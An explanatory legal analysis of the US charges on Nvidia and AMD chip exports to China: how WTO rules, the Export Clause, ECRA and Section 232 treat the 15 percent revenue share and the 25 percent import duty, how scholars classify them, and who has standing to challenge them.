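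The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes the interview Teter gave. Meeks, the committee's incoming chair, has promised to continue its investigation of Nvidia, according to ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026).

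## How do world trade rules classify the charge?

World trade rules generally prohibit export bans and quotas but leave most governments free to tax exports. By contrast, the US Constitution forbids export taxes but lets the government stop exports altogether.

The main text is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. The United States, China and Taiwan are all members. If one member complains about another, a panel of trade experts can rule on the dispute, and its report becomes binding once the membership adopts it. Five articles matter most for the chip charges:

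- **Article XI** prohibits restrictions on imports and exports "other than duties, taxes or other charges". It names quotas and export licenses among the ways a government might restrict trade.
- **Article VIII** covers fees connected with importing or exporting. A fee may not exceed the approximate cost of the service, protect domestic products or tax trade to raise revenue. Import and export duties fall outside this article.
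- **Article I** requires equal treatment. If a member gives one country an advantage in its export charges or formalities, it must give the same advantage to every other member.
- **Article II** holds each member to the maximum import duties it has promised.
- **Article XXI** excuses some measures that a member considers necessary for its essential security.

None of these articles caps an export tax. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) cites a casebook that identifies this gap as a major reason the GATT controls export restrictions poorly. When it joined the WTO, China promised to eliminate most of its export taxes, but the United States made no such promise.

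No WTO panel has ruled on American chip controls. China requested consultations, the first stage of a dispute, in December 2022 and last expanded its complaint in January 2025, months before the first charge. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a page from the US trade representative's office, lists the case as pending. No WTO member appears to have brought a dispute about either charge, so any classification of the charges under these rules is analysis rather than a ruling.

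### Japan's requests to its chipmakers

In 1986, Japan agreed with the United States to monitor the prices its chipmakers charged in other countries, to prevent sales below cost. Japan's trade ministry asked the companies not to export below their own costs, tracked their costs and prices, and issued forecasts to guide their production. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, complained that this restricted exports. Japan answered that its requests were not legally binding and that the companies were limiting exports in their own interest.

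The GATT panel in *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988) rejected that defense. Article XI refers to "measures", not laws, so a request can count if companies have enough reason to comply and the restriction depends on government action. Japanese exporters knew that their government had made a promise to Washington and that it could identify anyone who sold below cost. They also faced up to six months in prison if they failed to report their prices. The panel concluded that the requests differed from binding rules only in form.

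The GATT panel also ruled against the delays of up to three months that price monitoring had caused in issuing export licenses. An earlier case had treated import licenses issued within five working days as automatic, and so not as a restriction. The panel applied the same standard to exports. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that Japan later agreed to collect price information only after the chips had left the country.

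Under this ruling, the United States could not avoid responsibility for the 15 percent arrangement by arguing that no regulation required payment, because Nvidia needed licenses from the officials who expected the money. But that does not make the arrangement a restriction under Article XI. Japan's requests were meant to stop certain exports, while the arrangement allowed exports and took a share of the revenue, which looks like a "charge".

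### A customs fee of 0.22 percent

In December 1986, the United States began charging importers 0.22 percent of the value of their goods for customs processing. Canada and the European Economic Community complained. The United States argued in defense that the fee's total revenue would roughly match the total cost of the processing.

GATT's *United States Customs User Fee* (1987), a panel report that members adopted in February 1988, looked at the cost of processing each shipment. A percentage fee with no upper limit overcharges importers of valuable goods, because an expensive shipment does not necessarily take longer to process. The panel accepted that a percentage fee distorts trade less than a flat one, but said the treaty still required the fee to be linked to cost.

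It also objected that the fee charged importers for checking airline passengers, for processing other companies' exempt goods, and for two months of costs from before the fee began. These items made up most of an overstatement of more than $230 million in a $505 million budget.

Congress responded in 1990 by limiting the fee to between $21 and $400 for each formal entry, according to *U.S. Customs Service* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The 15 percent charge on a $3 million order of H20s would be $450,000, or 1,125 times that maximum.

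### How each part fares

The table leaves out the security exception, which could excuse a measure that breaks any of the other rules.

| | Article XI: restrictions | Article VIII: fees | Article I: equal treatment | Article II: import duty ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License requirement | Probably fails | Does not apply | Arguably fails | Does not apply |
| Volume cap | Fails | Does not apply | Probably fails | Does not apply |
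| 15 percent of revenue | Probably passes, as a charge | Fails if it is a fee | Probably fails | Does not apply |
| 25 percent import duty | Passes, as a duty | Does not apply | Passes on its face | Fails |

#### The license requirement and the volume cap

The United States could argue that "export licences" in Article XI means licenses used to divide up a quota, not security licenses. Jaffe finds some support for this in past disputes and calls China's case a close call. But a 1999 panel on Indian import rules held that any discretionary licensing system is a restriction, and BIS can refuse an H200 license even if the applicant meets every condition. The WTO also tells members to report all their quantitative restrictions, and its guidance lists Article XXI among the possible justifications. That listing would make little sense if security controls were outside Article XI.

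The equal-treatment claim has less precedent. An H200 needs a license for export to China but not to Germany, which seems to be the kind of difference Article I forbids, but no panel has applied the article to a security export control.

The volume cap, set at half of a chip's American shipments, is effectively a quota. A separate WTO agreement on investment measures lists a similar restriction as an example of what it prohibits: limiting a company's exports to a proportion of its local production. Article XI allows temporary export limits to relieve a critical shortage of essential products, but the cap has no end date and applies even when chips are plentiful.

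#### The share of revenue

If the 15 percent charge is a fee, it violates Article VIII because, like the customs fee, it rises with the value of the order and not with the cost of reviewing a license. The US government's best defense at the WTO would be that the payment is an export duty, which Article VIII does not cover. But the government needs to avoid that label in a US court.

The charge would be an unusual duty. A government normally publishes a duty and applies it to everyone who exports the product, but two companies negotiated this payment in return for licenses, which makes it look more like a fee for permission.

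Even if the 15 percent charge counts as an export duty, it has a problem under Article I, the equal-treatment rule, because it applied only to sales to China. The customs fee raised a similar issue because the United States had exempted goods from the poorest countries and parts of the Caribbean. India argued that these exemptions broke the rule. The GATT panel knew of no answer to India's argument, but made no finding because Canada and the Europeans had not raised the issue.

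The chips' route could also matter. If the H20s went directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, the United States could argue that it had not charged for exports from its own territory. Article XI refers to goods "destined for" another member but does not specify where they must be shipped from. China already complains that American rules control goods made in other countries, but no panel has decided how far the GATT limits such rules.

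#### The import duty

Articles VIII and XI do not cover the 25 percent duty because it is an import duty. It is a problem under Article II, which sets a ceiling on such duties. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the United States promised to charge no duty on computers and their parts, including products under the tariff codes that the January proclamation covers.

Fritz (2026), in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, argues that the government could use the same combination of licensing, compulsory testing and import duty for medicines or critical minerals. Using an import duty strengthens the government's legal position under the Export Clause but weakens it under the GATT. A published 25 percent tax on chip exports to every country probably wouldn't break any GATT rule, but a 25 percent import duty on a product with a promised rate of zero breaks one.

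A complaint could also cite Article V, which exempts goods from customs duties if they are only passing through a country on the way to another. An H200 that stops in the United States for testing between Taiwan and Shanghai may qualify. The United States could reply that the chip formally enters the country and that testing is more than a stop along the way.

### Who judges a security defense?

Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in listed circumstances. The two that might fit chips are trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military, and a "war or other emergency in international relations".

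Governments avoided testing this wording for decades. When Czechoslovakia complained in 1949 about American export licensing, the other members rejected its case by 17 votes to 1. They relied on the security exception and did not examine whether the licenses treated countries equally. No panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019, according to the Jean Monnet Program (2025), a publisher of trade law teaching materials.

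Panels have since ruled on this exception, or an identical one in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, in several disputes.

| Dispute | Measure | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes, because of the armed conflict |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Barriers to hiring Saudi lawyers | Yes |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster | No, there was no plausible link to security |
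| China and three others against the United States, 2022 | Section 232 duties on steel and aluminum | No, there was no emergency |
| Hong Kong against the United States, 2022 | Rule that Hong Kong goods carry the label "China" | No, there was no emergency |

Under these rulings, a government has wide freedom to decide what its security requires, but it must act in good faith and the measure must be plausibly connected to the threat. The panel decides for itself whether an emergency exists. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) describes the Russian ruling as opening the way for panels to review abuses of the exception.

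In its response to China's chip complaint, quoted by Jaffe, the United States called national security a political matter "not susceptible to review" by the WTO. It appealed both 2022 rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports the latest refusal. The rulings therefore never became binding, though a future panel could still follow their reasoning.

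For the chip licenses, Jaffe thinks the United States would struggle to prove an emergency but might succeed under the wording on military supply. He cites reports that Chinese military bodies have obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. No panel has yet decided how likely military use must be, and Czechoslovakia's 1949 objection that almost any industrial product could add to a country's "war potential" is still relevant.

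### Does taking money weaken the defense?

Critics of the charges see a conflict between security and revenue. A former George W. Bush administration official called the 15 percent deal "dangerous" because the controls exist to protect national security, according to Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025). The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that considering revenue in licensing decisions could lead to unwise sales, block safe ones and encourage corruption.

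China could use the payments as evidence of bad faith, because the US government restricted the H20 as a security risk and four months later agreed to allow its export in return for a share of the revenue. China's commerce ministry already accuses Washington of abusing export controls "in the name of national security" (*China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026).

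This evidence would probably not defeat the license requirement. The good-faith test is lenient, and a government can reasonably judge that an older chip is safe enough to sell under conditions while a newer one is not. The United States still refuses to sell China its most powerful chips at any price.

The charges are much harder to defend as security measures. In the Saudi case, the panel accepted the same security interest for both measures but excused only the one plausibly linked to it. A panel that took this approach to chips could excuse the license but reject the payment, which does nothing to keep chips from military users. The wording on military supply fits the payment especially badly, because a company owes the 15 percent only on sales that BIS has approved.

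The volume cap is easier to justify on security grounds because it could help preserve an American lead in computing power, which the government can plausibly call a security interest. But the cap rises as American sales rise, so it does not hold China's computing power to any fixed level.

The government would defend the 25 percent duty by citing its Section 232 finding that dependence on foreign chips threatens national security. The 2022 panel rejected a similar argument about steel and aluminum, holding that general concerns about military supply and critical infrastructure did not amount to an emergency in international relations.

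## How do scholars classify these arrangements?

No court or trade panel has classified either charge, so the labels come mainly from law professors, trade analysts and former officials. Some labels, such as "tax" or "fee", describe the payment itself, while others describe how the government obtained it, by striking a bargain or attaching a condition to a license. Many scholars use several of these labels, which they can do without contradiction.

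### An export tax under another name

Erik Jensen, who taught law at Case Western Reserve University and has written about the Export Clause's origins, told Fortune in August 2025 that the 15 percent charge did not take the usual form of a tax, but that he could not see what else to call it. Export Clause disputes are usually about whether a charge is a user fee, such as a docking fee at a government port, and Jensen saw no way to describe the chip payments as one. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Erik Jensen discusses President Trump’s Nvidia deal* (2026) reports that he also saw little room to justify the 25 percent charge.

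In The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Bulwark Article on Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax*, Ilya Somin argues that agreeing to pay an unconstitutional tax does not make it lawful. Otherwise, he reasons, the government could sell many of its other decisions, such as by demanding extra taxes before it defended someone against a foreign attack or enforced the criminal law. His examples are not quite parallel, since the government may lawfully refuse a chip license but is supposed to protect everyone. The argument works better for other discretionary permits, which officials could also start to sell.

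Somin compares the charge to Ship Money, which Charles I of England levied without Parliament's consent in the 1630s. He considers Trump's charge worse in one respect, because a written constitution expressly forbids it.

The best objection to the label is that the clause does not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan. In *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), CSIS trade specialist William Reinsch raises this objection about the 15 percent charge. He expects courts to reject another objection, that the companies owed a share of revenue rather than a sum per chip.

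Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that a government can tax exports without mentioning them if it taxes all producers equally and then subsidizes those that sell at home, so that only exporters bear the cost. He cited examples from Argentina, India and the European Union but knew of none in the United States. Five months later, Trump's proclamation followed a similar pattern, imposing a duty on every covered chip but exempting most domestic uses. Reason (2026) concludes that, after the exemptions, the duty applies only to chips for foreign customers.

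### Fritz's three-part mechanism

Fritz gives the most detailed account of how the 25 percent arrangement produces this result. He first argues that ordinary protectionism, the simplest explanation, is incomplete. A protective tariff shields domestic producers from foreign competition, but no American plant could make the H200 or the MI325X. The government also charges nothing on the same chips for most domestic uses.

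His own explanation combines three legal instruments. The export control gives the government a restriction that it can relax on its own terms. One of those terms is testing in an American laboratory, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on the way to its buyer. The government then charges an import duty on the chip when it enters. If the government removed any one of the three, the revenue would disappear.

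| Part removed | What Nvidia could do | Duty on a sale to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Export license requirement | Ship from Taiwan without asking BIS | None |
| Testing in the United States | Ship from Taiwan under a license | None |
| Import duty | Bring the chip in for testing and send it on | None |

The mechanism also needs the ban on drawback, a fourth part that Fritz does not list, because Nvidia could otherwise recover nearly all of the duty. The exemptions for domestic use keep most American buyers from paying the duty too, but they are not necessary for collecting money on sales to China.

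Fritz leaves open whether officials designed the mechanism or arrived at it without a plan. The evidence favors design. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House explained that the chips would undergo a security review in the United States and that the government would collect the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips arrived.

He concludes that the executive has acquired a power to tax exports that the Constitution reserved to Congress. The Constitution denies that power to Congress as well, so his conclusion understates his point.

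Fritz expects the mechanism to be reused for medicines or critical minerals, but the government would need all of its parts. Most medicines need no export license for most destinations, so BIS would first have to impose a license requirement and then justify testing in the United States. Drugs made in the United States would never owe the import duty. The mechanism works best on foreign-made goods that American export law still controls, and advanced chips fit that description unusually well.

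Fritz calls the government's other rationale, encouraging production in the United States, "secondary but real", though he leaves open whether the incentive is strong enough.

### An unlawful license fee

Dong also considers the charges to be taxes, but she first argues that they are fees. For the 15 percent charge, her fee label has an advantage over Jensen's and Somin's labels because ECRA's ban on license fees applies wherever the chips ship from.

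Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues (2025) discussed the same ban in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode, soon after the August deal. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, found it hard to see how the government could lawfully demand a fee in return for a license. But his conclusion depended on what the companies had promised, which nobody outside the talks knew. He raised the possibility that Nvidia would spend the money on American factories and pay the government nothing, an arrangement that would be much harder to call a fee.

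The government collects the 25 percent as an import duty, so Dong's label applies to it only if one treats the license rule and the proclamation as a single measure, as Fritz does.

### A bargain between the government and a company

The idea of regulation by deal comes from the 2008 financial crisis. The law professors Steven Davidoff Solomon and David Zaring used it to describe the government's individually negotiated rescues of failing banks. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes their observation that dealmakers use contracts to avoid some legal constraints and often look to negotiation as the source of their legitimacy. Trump's account of how Huang bargained him down from 20 percent to 15 fits this observation well.

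Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2018), in *Transactional Administration*, extended the idea to ordinary policy, such as Trump's deals with employers to keep jobs in the United States. Such deals avoid the public notice and comment that a regulation normally requires, and courts may have trouble reviewing them. They argue that officials should make a deal only if a reasonable interpretation of the law permits it, so calling the 15 percent a bargain does not remove the need to find a statute that authorizes it.

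The article also cites the Nixon administration's arrangement with foreign steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States, which a federal appeals court upheld in 1974. That precedent supports a president's power to negotiate trade restrictions with companies without a vote in Congress. It offers less support for collecting money from them, because the steelmakers paid the government nothing.

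Davidoff Solomon and Zaring propose that deals made outside an emergency include publication, a waiting period, equal treatment of similar companies and access to the courts for those harmed. The August deal met few of these conditions. The government published no terms and reportedly began issuing licenses two days after Huang met Trump, although Nvidia and AMD did face the same rate. The January arrangement is closer to a general rule because its terms are public and depend on technical thresholds, even if the duty bands fit two existing products. "Bargain" therefore describes the 15 percent charge in August better than the 25 percent duty in January.

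In *Regulation by Deal Comes to Higher Ed* (Balkinization, 2025), Columbia law professor David Pozen writes that regulation by deal might be justified when the government urgently needs to work with particular organizations, has authority from Congress, and has good reason to think that unpredictable terms would improve behavior. The financial crisis arguably met these conditions. Pozen was writing about Columbia University's settlement with the administration, weeks before the chip deal, but his test can easily be applied to that deal too. The administration named no statute for the 15 percent, and selling H20s to China was not an emergency.

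Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) favors a general rule over individual deals, which it says cost more to negotiate and are arbitrary and hard to predict. Even if a tax on chips that American companies make and sell abroad were justified, it argues, Congress should write the terms or clearly delegate that task to an agency.

#### Is the government a business partner?

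Some writers see the bargain as a form of partnership. Washington Monthly (2025) groups the chip payments with the government's stake in Intel and its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the government a say over some company decisions. Presidents of both parties have taken control of important companies before, but mostly temporarily. Fortune's examples include President Truman's seizures of coal mines in 1946 and steel mills in 1952, but the magazine found no earlier case in which the federal government took a percentage of export revenue in return for market access.

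The Tax Policy Center objects that the government, as a partner, shares the profits but takes none of the risk. For example, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge after the government restricted the H20 chip, and the government bore none of it.

Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* offers some support for deals of this kind, arguing that the law does not appear to stop officials from demanding shares during certain regulatory processes, including the foreign investment review that led to the U.S. Steel stake. Export licensing is a harder case for the government because ECRA explicitly bans fees.

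### A condition attached to a government benefit

BIS may attach conditions to an export license, so the government could defend the payment as one of them. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, anticipates this defense in Basis Point Insight's *America's National Security for Sale*. ECRA's examples of license conditions all concern how a technology may be used or shared, and by whom. Huq infers from this that Congress did not delegate its power to tax. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because conditions unlike the listed examples may also be allowed.

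The label also has a factual problem, because the Commerce Department reportedly left the 15 percent out of the licenses. If so, the companies had to agree to pay before they could get a license, but the license did not require payment. BIS could then have trouble treating nonpayment as a license violation.

The payment might also violate the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits what the government can demand in return for a benefit. The closest cases about money concern building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court required a connection between a permit condition and the harm that would justify refusing the permit. It extended this requirement to demands for money in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). A city can require a developer to pay for drainage that a new building makes necessary, but not for an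 unrelated project across town.

By that standard, a chip license can be conditioned on laboratory testing and customer screening, which address the risk that justifies requiring the license, but not on a share of revenue, which does not. The Washington Examiner's *For quid pro quo Trump, it’s pay-to-play in China* makes the same point with the example of a health inspector who withholds a restaurant's license until it promises money to the inspector's favorite charity. The chip money is supposed to go to the public, as the article acknowledges, but it is equally unrelated to the purpose of the license.

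Courts might not extend the test from building permits to exports. The permit cases protect an owner's right to compensation for property, whereas the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Challengers would need to identify another protection that the company was giving up. The Export Clause is the obvious candidate, so the condition theory depends partly on the export tax theory.

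### A new type of economic statecraft

Other scholars think the older categories miss what is new about these arrangements. Their work builds on *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023), which describes how governments have expanded security reviews of business deals, leading companies to renegotiate or abandon some of them.

Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, propose a typology based on what the government uses companies for. They identify five roles:

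- parts of a supply chain that matters for security, which prompts the government to get involved in the company;
- enforcers of economic restrictions, including on themselves;
- proxies that act for the government's security interests;
- sources of products that the government uses as leverage in negotiations;
- sources of money that the government extracts in return for security approvals.

The last role covers the chip payments, but Nvidia has played others. It is an enforcer because it must make sure that its buyers screen their customers. Its chips may also have served as leverage. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports semiconductor researcher Ray Wang's view that Washington agreed to license the H20 as part of a trade truce with Beijing and added the 15 percent payment later.

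In a shorter article, *Ban Pay-to-Play National Security Approvals*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2026) treat payments for security approvals as a separate problem. They write that earlier administrations also relied on companies for security purposes, but only the current one has demanded money for approvals. Their main example is the sale of TikTok's American operations, in which the investors paid the government about $2.5 billion at closing, out of an eventual $10 billion. They also include Intel, which fits less well because the government bought a tenth of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had already awarded.

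Whether a payment belongs in this category depends on what the company gets for it, regardless of which agency collects it or what the government calls it. The category includes an import duty on chips that must enter the country for inspection, but not ordinary filing fees that Congress has authorized.

*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, instead distinguishes between older and newer uses of laws such as Section 232. Presidents once used these laws mainly against foreign governments in particular crises, as when President Carter stopped imports of Iranian oil. Since the 2010s, they have used them to reshape American industry. The note's case studies are the 2018 steel and aluminum tariffs, the blocked sale of U.S. Steel and the worldwide tariffs of 2025. The chip duty fits the newer use in its stated purpose,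 to reduce dependence on foreign chips, but less well in its effect, since it falls mainly on chips that are later re-exported.

The note also cites scholars who see more continuity. Law professor Jack Goldsmith, for example, has pointed out that an earlier president imposed duties under IEEPA's predecessor.

A composite category does not give a judge a rule to apply. No statute regulates "economic statecraft", so a court would still have to test the license under ECRA and the duty under Section 232. The category is more useful to Congress, which can legislate against the combination. It also draws attention to the link between the license and the duty, which is easy to miss when each agency defends only its own part.

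### Is national security for sale?

Many critics argue that the purpose of the charge is revenue, because a payment does not make a dangerous chip sale to China safe, and the government has no reason to restrict a harmless one. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump's Unconstitutional Demand to Chipmakers to Fork Over Profits to Uncle Sam*, said the arrangement seemed like "bribery or blackmail, or both". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) treats the H20 as a smaller concern than officials using licenses as leverage over companies.

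Defenders reply that the risk depends on the chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H20 was several levels below the best American chips and raised no security concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Pay-For-Play Chips Deal Generates Alarm and Optimism*. This supports the sale but makes the license requirement harder to explain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's argument fits better with keeping a license. As Gordon reports, he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", while holding back better ones.

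Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the Biden administration had tried to strike a similar balance, holding back China's AI industry without giving Chinese companies more reason to replace American chips. Critics answer that China is already spending as much as it can on its own chips and that being able to buy a few more from Nvidia will not slow it down. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security added that the H20's fast memory makes it valuable for running AI models, though it is weak for training them. She suggested renting chips to Chinese customers through American cloud companies, which could later cut off access.

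Export controls have always distinguished degrees of risk, so critics oversimplify when they treat chips as either dangerous or harmless. The defenders' argument justifies allowing some chip sales, but not imposing a charge on those sales. If the goal is to keep Chinese developers using American technology, a charge doesn't help and may make Chinese chips more competitive.

A charge could in principle price the remaining risk, as a pollution tax does, but it would have to rise with the danger of the sale. The higher rate for the H200 than for the much weaker H20 looks like a step in that direction. But the H100, which has the same computing power as the H200, falls outside the duty, and no buyer pays more because of links to the Chinese military. Harrell made the same criticism of the 15 percent share. He said the government could reduce the risk by requiring a weaker chip or controlling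 who uses it, but that taking a share of the money doesn't reduce it.

He thought Trump had accepted the security case for selling the H20 and then saw a chance to raise money for the government. That fits the order of events, since the administration announced in July that it would allow the sales and negotiated the payment in August. Deeks and Eichensehr instead fear that the prospect of money will lead officials to approve more sales than they should. The difference affects how the payment is classified. If it was added after the decision to approve the sales, a court could treat it as a separate tax or fee and leave the licenses alone. If the payment bought the approval, the licensing decision itself is in doubt.

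### What depends on the label

Each label brings its own limits, and a different authority able to approve the charge.

| Label | Main legal limit | Who could authorize it | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export tax | Export Clause | Nobody, without a constitutional amendment | Where the chips ship from, and whether exports alone bear the charge |
| License fee | ECRA's ban | Congress | How closely the payment is tied to the license |
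| Import duty | Section 232 | The President, after a finding by the Commerce Secretary | Whether the duty reduces dependence on imports |
| Bargain | The statutes that govern the subject | Congress, or an agency with delegated power | The terms, and what officials threatened |
| License condition | ECRA's purposes and the limits on conditions | BIS, if the condition serves those purposes | Whether the condition reduces the risk of the export |
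| Composite measure | The limits on each part | Whoever may authorize each part | How the parts work together |

The label may also affect how closely judges review an arrangement. Courts often defer to the President on foreign affairs and national security, but some justices demand clear authority from Congress for major economic policies. The Harvard Law Review note argues that administrations exploit this difference by promoting a measure to the public as industrial policy and defending it in court as foreign affairs. It recommends that courts apply the stricter approach to the new economic statecraft.

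Evidence that matters to one claim can be irrelevant to another. Shipping records showing that every H20 left from Taiwan would probably defeat the export tax claim against the 15 percent payment, but they would not weaken the fee claim. An email in which an official refused to issue licenses until Nvidia agreed to pay would strengthen the fee claim and make the payment look less voluntary, but it would not show where the chips were exported from.

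## Who can challenge or change these arrangements?

Lawsuits often reveal shipping records and officials' emails, but the companies best placed to sue over the charges may not do so because they want the licenses. If Nvidia persuaded a court that the government could not collect 25 percent on its H200s, the Bureau of Industry and Security could refuse its next application. The Congressional Research Service cites this risk as a reason chip companies might not challenge the arrangement. Anyone else who sues must bring a claim that the Export Control Reform Act does not bar and show that winning would help them.

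### Claims against BIS

A business harmed by a federal agency usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary, contrary to law or made without following a required procedure. ECRA exempts BIS's actions from this review, so a rival can't get an H200 license overturned just by showing that BIS reasoned badly.

Dong argues that courts can still hear a claim that BIS broke a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition, and that ECRA's ban on license fees is such a prohibition. She notes that the plaintiffs in the two earlier cases challenging BIS's authority could not name a command that BIS had broken. One plaintiff was Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS put on the Entity List over forced labor. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington found nothing in ECRA that clearly forbade a listing on human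 rights grounds.

Such claims seldom succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. A challenger with the better reading of the fee ban could still lose, because the violation has to be clear. This requirement most weakens a claim against the 25 percent duty, since the government can plausibly argue that a customs duty isn't a fee.

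Courts can also still hear constitutional claims, according to Dong's reading of *Webster v. Doe* (1988). In that case, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the statute left dismissals to the director's discretion. An Export Clause claim is well suited to this approach because it does not depend on any statute.

Dong's other constitutional claim, that the President took Congress's power to tax, is less secure. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court refused to treat every complaint that a president exceeded a statute as a constitutional one. The duty rests on Section 232, so judges might treat a challenge to it as an ordinary statutory dispute. The government has not published a statutory basis for the 15 percent, so the constitutional claim is easier to keep separate there.

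Government lawyers would probably also urge judges to stay out of a national security matter. Dong replies that the challenge concerns only the payment and does not contest BIS's technical judgments about chips.

### Claims for a refund

ECRA's limits on judicial review do not apply to Section 232 duties. The Court of International Trade hears nearly all tariff disputes, and an importer that has paid the duty generally has two years to sue there. But the Federal Circuit, which hears the appeals, sets aside a president's tariff decision only for a clear misreading of the statute, a significant procedural violation or action outside the power that Congress delegated.

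An importer that does not need an export license would make a better plaintiff than Nvidia. Suppose a bank pays the duty on H200s for its own 20-megawatt site in Ohio, which is too small for the data center exemption. A refund would make up the bank's loss, and BIS has no license to withhold from it. But the bank's chips stay in the country, so it could not use the Export Clause and would have to argue that the duty falls outside Section 232. The Secretary of Commerce could also exempt the bank's use of the chips, and the bank could then contest only the duties it had already paid.

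If Nvidia or AMD paid any of the 15 percent, it could sue to recover the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims that the government took a payment unlawfully. The time limit is six years, so a company could wait until at least August 2031, when it might have less to fear from the officials who grant its licenses. It would still have to overcome the argument that it agreed to pay.

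### Standing

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the plaintiff itself has suffered or will soon suffer. The injury must be traceable to the challenged conduct, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it. General objections to how the government raises money do not qualify. Most complaints by individual members of Congress also fail under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court denied six members standing to challenge a law they said weakened Congress's power. Senator Wyden and Representative Neal can therefore investigate the charges much more easily than sue over them.

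Dong thinks that many businesses meet the test. Her argument starts from Trump's remarks, which suggest that he would not have approved the licenses without the payments. If so, anyone whom the licenses harm can trace that harm to the charge. Her candidates include:

- **Rival sellers in China.** Huawei and Cambricon make competing chips, and server makers such as Inspur and Lenovo compete with Nvidia's complete systems.
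- **Cloud providers.** Amazon and Oracle rent computing power to ByteDance, which might rent less if it could buy chips.
- **AI developers.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral compete with the Chinese companies that receive the chips.
- **Chip customers outside China.** They may wait longer or pay more if Nvidia sends chips to China or gives H200s the production capacity that its newer chips need.
- **Other users of TSMC's plants.** Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom reportedly depend on the same manufacturing processes.
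- **Chinese buyers.** They suffer if Nvidia raises its price to cover the charge.
- **States that tax Nvidia.** They may collect less if the charge lowers its income.

Some of these injuries have become harder to prove since Dong wrote in January 2026. BIS's November rule restricts large rentals to Chinese companies, so a cloud provider would have to show that it lost business to the licensed chips rather than to the rule. Nvidia must also certify to BIS that its exports will not delay American customers' chip orders, which makes it harder for those customers to prove a delay.

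Timing also makes it difficult for rivals to sue. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick testified in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China, so a rival suing that spring could not have shown lost sales. Sales in the three months to late October did injure rivals, but Nvidia then halted shipments with no plans to resume. A plaintiff seeking an order against future conduct must show a future injury, whereas an importer can reclaim duty it has paid whatever Nvidia does next.

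### Would striking down the charge help?

For most of Dong's candidates, the weak link is the remedy. Huawei loses business because Nvidia sells chips in China, whether or not Nvidia pays the government for permission. If a court struck down only the charge, Nvidia could keep its licenses and sell on better terms. Nvidia itself warned in August 2025 that the 15 percent could "benefit competitors that are not subject to such arrangements", according to Lee (2025), in *Does White House Stand Between Nvidia and $50 Billion?*

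| Plaintiff | Charge ends, licenses continue | Charge and licenses both end |
|---|---|---|
| Rival seller in China | No better off, perhaps worse | Better off |
| Cloud provider with Chinese customers | No better off, perhaps worse | Better off |
| AI developer competing with Chinese firms | No better off, perhaps worse | Better off |
| Chip customer outside China | No better off | Better off |
| Chinese buyer | Better off if Nvidia had passed on the charge | Worse off |
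| State that taxes Nvidia | Better off | Depends on Nvidia's profit margin in China |

A challenge by rivals or American customers depends on the licenses ending if the charge is struck down. Dong infers from Trump's remarks that they would, but the evidence for the H20 chip is mixed. If Harrell is right that Trump had accepted the case for selling the chip before asking for money, the licenses might have survived without the payment.

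The link is stronger for the H200, because Trump announced the sales and the 25 percent charge together. But the Court of International Trade could strike down the duty and leave the separate license rule in force. The ruling would then help a rival only if BIS responded by refusing licenses. Courts require that a ruling be likely to remedy the plaintiff's injury, and a prediction about how officials will react may be too speculative.

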